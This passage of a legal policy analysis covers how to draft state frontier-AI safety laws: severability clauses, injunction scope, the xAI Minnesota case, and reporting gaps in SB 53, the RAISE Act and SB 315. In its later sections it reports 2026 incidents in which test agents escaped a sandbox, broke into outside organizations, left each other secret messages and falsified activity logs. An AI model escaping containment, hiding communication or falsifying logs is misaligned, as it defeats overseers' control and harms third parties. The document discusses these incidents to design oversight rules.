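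SB 53's summaries of catastrophic risk have this weakness, because a court that thinks they compel opinions will think so about every developer. A law that covers a dozen companies is at least a much smaller dragnet than California's donor rule. The senator can make the demand smaller still by asking for sensitive documents only when there is a reason:

> The agency may require a developer to provide its internal risk assessments only after a critical safety incident or other specific evidence of danger. The request shall be in writing and state the reason.

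A regulator that may ask only after an incident won't find the danger that hasn't yet caused one.

### How courts sever

If a court holds one provision invalid, it must decide whether the rest of the law stays in force. State law governs this question for a state statute, even in federal court. Most courts look for a severability clause, check whether the remaining provisions work by themselves, and ask whether the legislature would have enacted them without the invalid one. Some states also have a general rule on severability. Illinois law, for example, makes the provisions of its statutes severable by default if the rest can operate without the invalid one.

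California's test has three parts:

- **Grammatical:** the court can remove the invalid words without making nonsense of the others.
- **Functional:** what remains is complete in itself.
- **Volitional:** the legislature would have adopted the remainder if it had foreseen the ruling.

A severability clause is good evidence on the last point but can't settle the other two.

A cross-reference can cause one provision to fail along with another, as in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. California's children's online safety law gave businesses 90 days to fix a violation before the state could seek penalties, but only if they had substantially complied with the duty to write risk reports. The Ninth Circuit blocked that duty, and it blocked the grace period too because the wording of the grace period depended on the duty. It sent the rest of the law back to the trial court.

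The senator's bill has the same flaw. Its duties are five items in one long sentence, and the auditor has to check compliance with "subsections (a) through (d)". If (c), the framework duty, fell, a company could argue that the audit duty no longer made sense. Separate sections and a few extra words solve this:

> The auditor shall report whether the developer complied with each duty in this act that is in force.

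Removing an exemption can make a law stricter. Congress banned most automated calls to cell phones in 1991 and in 2015 exempted calls collecting debts owed to or guaranteed by the government. Political consultants who wanted to make automated calls sued. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (*AAPC*, 2020), six justices agreed that the exemption unconstitutionally favored debt collection over political speech. But seven voted to strike the exemption and keep the ban, so the consultants won their constitutional argument and still couldn't make their calls. Justice Neil Gorsuch thought it odd to remedy a free-speech violation by restricting more speech.

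If an AI law exempts news or religious models, a court could likewise strike down the exemption and extend the law's duties to everyone. That would preserve the law's protection, but the legislature might not have wanted it. Legislators should state in the bill whether they would prefer that result or having the duties struck down.

### A clause for the sample bill

The usual severability clause is one sentence saying that if any provision is invalid, the rest remain in force. The senator can tell a court much more:

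An AI safety law can state that each section imposes a separate duty, so that if a court holds a section invalid, or holds that the state may not apply it to a person or model, every other section and application stays in force. It can also include fallbacks. If the state may not require a developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments, the developer must instead publish the date and measured result of each test. If the state may not require that either, the developer must give the same information to the agency in confidence. If the law covers only developers above a revenue threshold and that test is invalid, the law can apply to every frontier developer, beginning 180 days after the judgment. If the state may not charge developers a fee, the agency can pay the cost of the law from general appropriations. If a court finds that some duties cannot stand together, the law can require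 the court to remove them in this order until the rest can: refusing certain requests, publishing risk summaries, publishing the framework, submitting to audits, testing, and reporting incidents. The law can also state that the legislature would have enacted the duty to protect model weights without any of the other duties.

Subsection (e) starts with the duties most exposed to a free-speech challenge and ends with the ones the senator most needs to keep. The publication and audit duties come early partly because the state can still enforce the duties on testing, incident reporting and security without them.

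Fallbacks like those in (b) have a precedent. In 1985 Congress gave the Comptroller General, the head of its auditing office, power to determine automatic spending cuts, and anticipated that a court might object. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down that power and put the statute's written alternative into effect, without having to guess what Congress would have wanted. The alternative was much weaker than the original because it required both houses and the president to approve the cuts in a new law, and a fallback that needs another vote offers little protection.

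They also carry a risk in court. A company could tell a judge applying strict scrutiny that the state has written down its own less restrictive alternative and should have used it from the start. The senator's findings need to answer this by explaining what the fallback loses:

> Confidential reports protect the public less than published ones, because hospitals and researchers cannot use them to compare models.

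The state would need evidence to support that sentence, such as examples of hospitals that changed a purchase after reading published test results. Without it, the confidential version should probably be the main rule.

Subsection (c) would also lead some small developers to oppose the bill, because a court ruling could bring them under the act. The senator could instead let the act lapse if the revenue test fails, but then a successful challenge to the revenue threshold alone would end the whole act.

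### What a clause can't rescue

A severability clause can't repair a definition that every duty uses. If a court finds "catastrophic risk" too vague, the duties covering testing, frameworks and incident reports all lose their meaning. California had this problem in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Christopher Kohls's suit over election deepfakes. The judge, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, found phrases such as "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's "electoral prospects" too subjective. At the hearing, the state's lawyer took no position on whether the law covered the Kamala Harris parody that started the case.

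That law had a severability clause, and California asked the judge to use it to remove the font-size rule that made the parody label fill the screen. He refused, because the trimmed law would have required labels on satire but not on altered videos meant to deceive. Removing part of a law can leave it regulating less harmful speech while exempting more harmful speech, and a court applying strict scrutiny treats that gap as evidence that the law doesn't serve its stated purpose. Before relying on severance, the senator's staff should read the bill with each section crossed out in turn and ask whether the remainder still has a sensible rationale.

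Courts may also decline to separate a law's valid applications from its invalid ones. A 2013 Texas abortion law declared every word and every application severable from all the others. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt* (2016), the Supreme Court refused to go through the possible applications one at a time and struck down the challenged requirements altogether. The decision is now weaker authority on this point, because in *Dobbs* (2022), which ended the constitutional right to abortion, the Court criticized its earlier abortion cases for ignoring ordinary severability rules. But a trial judge facing a long list of applications may still find it simpler to strike down a whole requirement. A clause saying that the act applies "to the extent the Constitution allows" is even less useful, since it leaves a developer to guess what the act requires.

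### Whom an injunction protects

When a challenger wins, the damage to the state also depends on whom the order protects. *Trump v. CASA* (2025) concerned nationwide orders blocking President Trump's limits on birthright citizenship. The Supreme Court held, 6 to 3, that federal trial courts probably lack the power to issue such universal injunctions. An order may go only as far as needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. The Court based this limit on the authority Congress gave federal courts in 1789, so it also applies when they block state laws, though state courts follow their own rules.

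A 2026 case in Montana shows the effect. The state's 2025 law restricts AI-made images of candidates in the 60 days before an election. Dan Bartel, a former legislator, ran a political committee that mailed pictures of candidates holding pride flags and, according to *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), a page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represented him, one of a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills from a gas pump. Candidates and their allies filed complaints, and he sued. Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* reports that Judge Susan Watters found the law probably violated his rights, partly because of its exceptions for satire and parody. Citing the Supreme Court's limit, she blocked enforcement only against Bartel and his committee. Any other group planning a similar mailer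 still risks penalties and would have to bring its own suit.

The California judge did the same for Kohls, holding the deepfake law invalid on its face but protecting only the named plaintiffs from enforcement. A facial ruling therefore no longer guarantees that a law stops operating. Others can still cite it as a strong argument in later cases, and an appellate decision would bind the trial judges below.

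Frontier AI laws gain less from *CASA* than the Montana law did, because they cover so few companies. An injunction won by a trade association usually protects its members, and one association could include nearly every covered developer. If one company sues alone, the state can keep enforcing the law against its competitors, which then have a good reason to sue too. An attorney general can also concede more than a court could order, as Colorado's did when he agreed not to enforce his state's law against anyone.

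### A late suit in Minnesota

Timing can decide a case before a judge reaches the First Amendment. Minnesota's House File 1606 (HF 1606) bars companies from letting users make realistic images that add an intimate body part to a photo of an identifiable person. *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026) describes it as a strict-liability law, with fines of up to $500,000 each time a company gives a user access. Legislators passed it with one vote against, and it became law on May 7, 2026. xAI, whose Grok chatbot makes images, sued on July 27, five days before the law was to take effect on August 1.

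The company had a serious argument that the law was overbroad. It said the law doesn't require knowledge, distribution or lack of consent, and has no exemption for medicine or art. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's law against sharing private sexual images partly because it contained many of those limits. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) quotes a critic's example of a woman who uploads a picture of herself in a sundress and asks Grok to put her in a bikini. Because the law's definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh, the critic thinks the company would be breaking the law.

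Judge Donovan Frank didn't rule on any of this. On July 31 he refused emergency relief, writing in *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) that a delay of nearly three months "suggests that harm is not immediate". On September 4 he denied a preliminary injunction for the same reason and added that the balance of harms "tips steeply" toward the state, according to passages quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). AI Challenge Watch's case tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, confirms that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the merits.

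He had some support from the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for Minnesota. In February it had refused to block the state's 2023 law on election deepfakes because a legislator challenging the law had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). But 81 days is much less than 16 months, and a company needs time to study a law and prepare a case. Courts also usually treat even a brief loss of free-speech rights as irreparable harm, which is Techdirt's main complaint about the ruling.

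On October 2, four weeks after the state's win, the Eighth Circuit blocked the law while xAI appeals. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*, so it is unclear whether the judges disagreed with the finding of delay or thought the law was likely to fail. xAI had disputed that finding, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in xAI lawsuit*. The appeal was still pending in early November. Kosseff thinks it may settle what state of mind a law must require before an AI company is liable, though the court could decide the appeal on timing alone.

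Minnesota's AI nudification law still had some effect during the two months it was in force. According to eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, it led xAI to change Grok before the September ruling. A company may comply rather than risk penalties while it waits for a court to decide.

A drafter can't make a challenger sue late, and shouldn't plan on it. Kohls filed his case on the day Governor Newsom signed the California law and had an injunction 15 days later. What the senator controls is when each duty begins:

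> The duty to protect model weights takes effect 60 days after the governor signs this act. The duties to publish documents take effect nine months after signing.

The duty safest from a First Amendment challenge takes effect first, and a dispute over the publication duty gives a judge no reason to delay it. Waiting nine months to start the publication duty also gives a court time to decide the harder questions on full briefs, and a company that waits until the final week to sue will have trouble claiming an emergency. The drawback is that developers can release models during those nine months without publishing anything about them, and some may rush a release before the deadline.

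## Which catastrophic risks each design leaves uncovered

The senator's severability clause would keep the duty to protect model weights in force even if a court struck down the rest of her bill. But that duty does nothing to stop a model from explaining how to grow a pathogen or breaking into another company's computers during a test. Before she settles for the duties most likely to survive, she needs to know which disasters they wouldn't cover.

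The table rates six designs against six ways a catastrophe could happen, and the ratings are judgments. Developer duties are the senator's rules on testing, security, frameworks and audits. A compute trigger protects nobody by itself, so its column shows whether duties that depend on it would apply. The disclosure column uses the definition of a critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois share, and the liability column uses the senator's rules on knowledge and recklessness.

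| Route to catastrophe | Developer duties | Compute trigger | Disclosure | Purchasing conditions | Fault-based liability | Agency rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous help from a model's answers | Partial: must test, may still release | Reaches the largest models | Partial: shows test results | Only the model sold | Partial: after an attack, if the developer knew | Partial: rules on answers are hard to defend |
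| Stolen weights | Strong before a theft, nothing after | Reaches the largest models | Weak: theft alone isn't reportable | Only the model sold | Weak: reckless security at most | Strong: can update security standards |
| Agents acting without authorization in training or internal use | Weak: testing is due only before release | Reaches large training runs from the start | Weak: most near misses aren't reportable | None | Weak: requires a mass-casualty attack | Strong: can require isolation |
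| Small model with dangerous capability | None | Misses it | None | Only if the state buys it | Partial: the developer may be unable to pay | None, unless the agency can widen coverage |
| Open weights altered after release | Weak: tests cover the original | Usually misses whoever alters them | Weak: describes the original | None | Partial: if the developer knew the risk | Weak: limits on publishing are hard to defend |
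| Developer that sells nothing to government | Apply | Reaches large developers | Applies | None | Applies | Apply |

### Gaps in the definitions

The three states' laws leave a gap for stolen weights because of how they define a critical safety incident. All three tell large developers to describe and follow security practices for unreleased weights. But in California's SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, unauthorized access to weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and New York and Illinois use the same words. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model but hadn't yet hurt anyone, the company would have no duty under these laws to report the theft to the state.

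An analysis by the California Legislature suggests how this happened. Amendments to SB 53 reduced certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The senator can restore the missing category:

> "Critical safety incident" includes any unauthorized copying of a covered model's weights, whether or not anyone is hurt.

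A theft is an event, so reporting it requires little opinion, and the wider definition adds little First Amendment risk. The report would let investigators and other developers respond before someone used the stolen weights, though it wouldn't recover them.

Small models are harder to regulate. As training becomes more efficient, the duties tied to a fixed compute threshold cover less of the danger each year. Liability doesn't need a threshold, so the senator could apply the liability section to developers of any size, but a start-up with $3 million in the bank can't compensate the families of 300 people. She could require insurance before release, but then an insurer would in effect decide which models reach the public, and a challenger would compare that to a license.

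Published weights create a different gap, because the danger may come from a version that the developer never tested. The state laws usually don't cover a user who strips out a model's safeguards. The senator can't do much about that user, but she can change what the developer has to find out:

> A developer that intends to publish a covered model's weights shall also run the tests in this act on a version of the model with its safeguards removed.

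The clause leaves the developer free to publish. It also makes the liability rule more useful, since a company that saw a dangerous result and published anyway could no longer say it didn't know. But the liability rule applies only after an attack, and a developer overseas might ignore both rules. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that many freely available models come from abroad.

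Purchasing conditions don't cover companies without government customers. Government contracts can also weaken other protections, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. SB 53 doesn't apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal agency and a frontier developer. A federal contract that required a developer to drop a safeguard might therefore override the developer's duty to follow its own framework. The senator should leave that exception out of her bill, although a federal law could still override the bill.

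### What the state laws required in July 2026

The risk in the row on agents acting without authorization has already happened. In summer 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. Agents escaped the isolated test environment and in July broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents joined the attack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing.

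Only SB 53 was in force at the time. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the start dates for Illinois, and the New York State Senate lists the RAISE Act as taking effect in January 2027.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Before an incident | Framework that covers internal use; regular summaries of internal risks | The same, on a schedule the state office accepts | The same, plus a yearly audit |
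| Deadline after an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one occurred | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one occurred |

Before the attack, SB 53 required OpenAI to follow a framework describing how it managed catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model would get around its controls. OpenAI also had to send the state a summary of its assessments of these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law did not require the company to isolate its tests or specify how to do so.

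After the attack, a reporting duty would have arisen only if the event fit one of four categories:

- **Access to weights:** the definition requires a death or injury, and none was reported.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk:** this means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Nobody has reported harm on that scale.
- **Loss of control:** OpenAI lost control of its agents, but this category also requires a death or injury.
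- **Deception:** a model must deceive its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Nobody has to be hurt.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold". KQED says the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute's exclusion is narrower. It appears only in the deception category and covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, but according to Mission Local's summary of a report by the research nonprofit METR, the agents also left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs.

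METR published that report in late August, after the hearing. Its findings give the state a reasonable argument that OpenAI should have reported the incident. OpenAI could answer that misleading log entries in a hacking test don't show an increased risk of mass death or a billion-dollar loss. But a law meant to warn the state about dangerous models shouldn't leave an event like this to such a close argument. The senator can settle it:

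> "Critical safety incident" includes any case in which a covered model enters a computer system without the permission of the system's owner.

A separate duty should apply before anyone has to file a report:

> A developer testing or using a covered model that can break into computers shall take reasonable measures to isolate the model from outside systems, monitor its network activity, and stop it if it leaves the isolated environment.

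These two clauses cover the worst AI incident of the year so far and are among the easiest to defend in court, because they regulate conduct. They wouldn't guarantee safety, since OpenAI had already tried to isolate its models but missed a software flaw. The phrase "reasonable measures" would let a court consider whether the company should have found the flaw or stopped the agents sooner.

The later laws in New York and Illinois would have changed less than one might expect. Both use the same four categories, so a state official could have reached the same answer. They require a company to report sooner, and a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough, but the company must still believe that the event fits the definition. New York's RAISE Act also covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. One of the models in the attack was unreleased,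 and a company could argue that the act doesn't cover such a model if it runs only on servers elsewhere.

The Illinois audit would have made more difference if it had been in force. OpenAI gave METR and another research group, Redwood Research, access to investigate, but the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Under SB 315, an auditor must get all materials reasonably necessary to judge whether the company followed its framework. Without an audit, even California's lawmakers can't tell whether companies are following the law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

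Wiener believes that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the attack. He is plausibly right about the bill's shutdown and audit duties, which applied whether or not anyone was hurt. But its general duty of care concerned only critical harms, which had to be far larger than any damage reported from the attack.

Employees may be the state's best source on a near miss. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if no reportable incident has occurred. This protection compels no speech because employees choose whether to report. It does not cover contractors, whom California's amendments removed. CSIS notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection.

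On September 4, 2026, Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois responded to the attack by asking AI companies to form a voluntary safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). All three had worked on their states' frontier AI laws.

### Anthropic's breaches and OpenAI's Critical rating

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during badly configured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). SB 53 was in force throughout and, as with OpenAI, required a framework and summaries of internal risk beforehand. Nobody reported deaths or injuries, and a mistake in setting up a test doesn't require the model to deceive anyone, so even the deception category probably didn't apply.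 Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover these incidents. The RAISE Act and SB 315 wouldn't have covered them either, unless Illinois's auditor found that Anthropic had broken its own framework. The senator's revised definition would have made each break-in reportable.

With GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, the warning came before any known disaster. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out a Critical cyber rating for Astra, the highest level in its own framework. It began giving selected organizations access on September 3, and in *Path to Astra*, published that month, it named Astra its first model at that level.

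If Astra's training exceeded 10^26 operations, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, which can be in a system card, no later than that first access. The law didn't require the state's approval. The Critical rating itself triggered no report because the law's definition of an incident covers events, not capabilities. The state might have learned about the model's internal use only from the next periodic summary.

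After the release, OpenAI had to follow whatever its own framework said about Critical models. The RAISE Act would have added little except a say for the state in the schedule of internal-risk summaries. From 2028, an Illinois auditor would have checked whether the company took the steps its framework promised. The senator could make the rating itself a trigger:

> A developer that places a covered model in the highest risk level of its own framework shall tell the agency within 72 hours.

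Under this design, the company confidentially reports a decision it has already made, in its own terms. But a company that wants to avoid the consequence could raise the threshold for its highest level, or delay the rating until after release.

### When the company writes the rules

That kind of evasion is possible because these laws mostly enforce promises the companies write for themselves, so a company that promises little has little to violate. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee acknowledged in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose facts and lets the public judge them.

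A company can also weaken its promises later. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for handling dangerous capabilities, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

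A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, its rivals will continue, and the most powerful models may end up with developers that take fewer precautions. But companies in this industry normally have a competitor close behind, so a pledge with that exception may rarely apply. KQED cites a Future of Life Institute index which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

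SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge on February 24, and it allowed the change. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the pledge was part of the framework that Anthropic maintained under the act, California could have sought a penalty if the company had ignored it before February 24, but the same conduct would have been lawful afterward. If the pledge was only in a separate voluntary policy, the duty to follow a framework never applied to it. California could still penalize a materially misleading statement about safety practices, but that wouldn't cover a company that openly abandons a promise.

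The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small, at less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to owe it.

The senator can slow down a retreat without dictating what a framework says:

> A change to a framework takes effect 90 days after the developer publishes it. The developer may begin any additional safety measure at once.

For 90 days the state could enforce the old promise, and customers, employees and legislators would have time to object. The clause applies to every change, so no official has to judge the company's opinions by deciding whether a new policy is weaker. But a company may not make a promise that it can't quickly withdraw.

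A minimum standard in the statute avoids that problem. The senator's duties to secure weights and isolate dangerous tests would apply regardless of a company's framework, and neither depends on the content of a model's answers. It is much harder to write a constitutional minimum standard for answers, which Salib thinks is the most important part.

### Must safety laws limit what models say?

Salib claims that effective safety laws must "by technical necessity" limit outputs. Because developers can't read a model's weights, he argues, they can't remove a dangerous answer in advance as a programmer would fix a line of code. The rules also have to apply well before the harm occurs, since nobody can recall a virus once it has been released.

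Part of the disagreement comes from the word "output", which covers both a paragraph that a person reads and a command that an agent runs on a server. A state can restrict commands that break into computers without restricting any idea, as it does with human hackers. Salib is largely right that the law has to reach the outputs of agents, but it can do that without a broad rule on speech. The hard cases are answers that teach a person how to do harm.

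Lawfare's essay instead proposes restricting the release of dangerous weights. But developers determine whether weights are dangerous partly by checking whether the model will produce dangerous answers. The proposal therefore has much in common with Salib's, and both rely on courts applying a deferential test.

The scholars Salib criticizes would reject that test for many outputs. He says Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson suggest that outputs are often the speech of the AI's creators, while Cass Sunstein treats them as the speech of users. If a court agrees with either view, a broad rule on outputs would face strict scrutiny, though Salib concedes that some narrow rules might survive it.

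A state can also reduce dangerous help without judging the content of a model's answers, by requiring developers to check the identity of customers who want access to advanced biology tools or to monitor accounts for signs of an attack. These measures don't work once the weights are public. Even when a company complies with all of them, its model could teach a patient attacker who seems legitimate.

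Salib's claim is therefore strongest for the first row of the comparison table, where every design leaves a real gap. It is much weaker for stolen weights and for agents acting without authorization, because rules about conduct address those dangers directly. The evidence is weakest for the route where speech limits might matter most. The 2026 break-ins were conduct, and the randomized trial in biology found no clear benefit for novices. This gives legislatures a reason to be cautious about a broad output rule, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

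### A calculation with invented numbers

The senator could try to compare a broad law with a narrow one by multiplying the risk each would cover by its chance of surviving in court. The figures below are invented to illustrate the method.

Suppose a broad law that includes limits on AI models' answers would address 80 percent of the catastrophic risk and have a 30 percent chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge, while a narrow law covering only conduct and a few factual reports would address 40 percent and have a 90 percent chance.

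| | Share of risk covered | Chance of surviving | Expected coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad law | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Narrow law | 40% | 90% | 36% |

The narrow law has the higher expected coverage, although it would cover half as much as the broad law if both survived. The broad law would need a 45 percent chance of surviving (36 / 80) to match it.

This assumes that the broad law stands or falls as a whole, but a severability clause could save part of it. Suppose the broad law consists of the narrow law plus a rule on answers, with each part covering 40 percent of the risk. Both parts survive in 30 percent of cases. In another 60 percent the conduct rules are valid but the answer rule isn't, and in the remaining 10 percent everything falls. The result then depends on whether the court severs the answer rule or strikes down the whole law. If s is the chance that it severs, the broad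 law's expected coverage is:

(0.30 × 80%) + (0.60 × s × 40%) = 24% + (24% × s)

The same method gives the break-even chance for each value of s, holding the conduct rules' own chance at 90 percent.

| Chance that the court severs | Broad law's expected coverage | Break-even chance that the whole broad law survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24% | 45% |
| 25% | 30% | 39% |
| 50% | 36% | 30% |
| 75% | 42% | 18% |
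| 100% | 48% | 0% |

With these numbers, the broad law is the better choice if the court is more likely than not to sever. If severance were certain, adding the answer rule would not reduce expected coverage. The senator could come close to that certainty by putting the rule in a separate bill, because a judge who struck it down would have no reason to touch the other act. But the separate bill might not pass, since legislators could vote for the popular duties and against the controversial one.

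The result also depends on how much of the risk the narrow law covers. Someone who accepts Salib's view would say that a law without limits on answers covers far less than 40 percent. If it covered 20 percent, its expected coverage would be 18 percent, below the broad law's 24 percent without severability. The narrow law has the higher expected coverage only if it covers more than about 27 percent of the risk. Nobody has a reliable figure for that share, so two legislators who agree on each law's odds in court could still choose different laws.

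The sum omits the lawful answers that doctors, researchers and novelists would lose under the broad law, which is the loss the First Amendment exists to prevent. It also doesn't account for the years the public goes without protection if a court blocks a law in its first month, even if the state wins on appeal, while a duty that nobody challenges starts working at once. However, a law can change companies' behavior before any ruling, as Minnesota's image law did when xAI altered Grok.

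An answer rule could also make the conduct duties next to it less likely to survive, because it might persuade a judge that the legislature wanted to control ideas. A broad law puts neighboring states' laws at risk too, because a loss on appeal would bind trial judges in other cases. If California lost such a case in the Ninth Circuit, Washington and Oregon would have to draft around the ruling.
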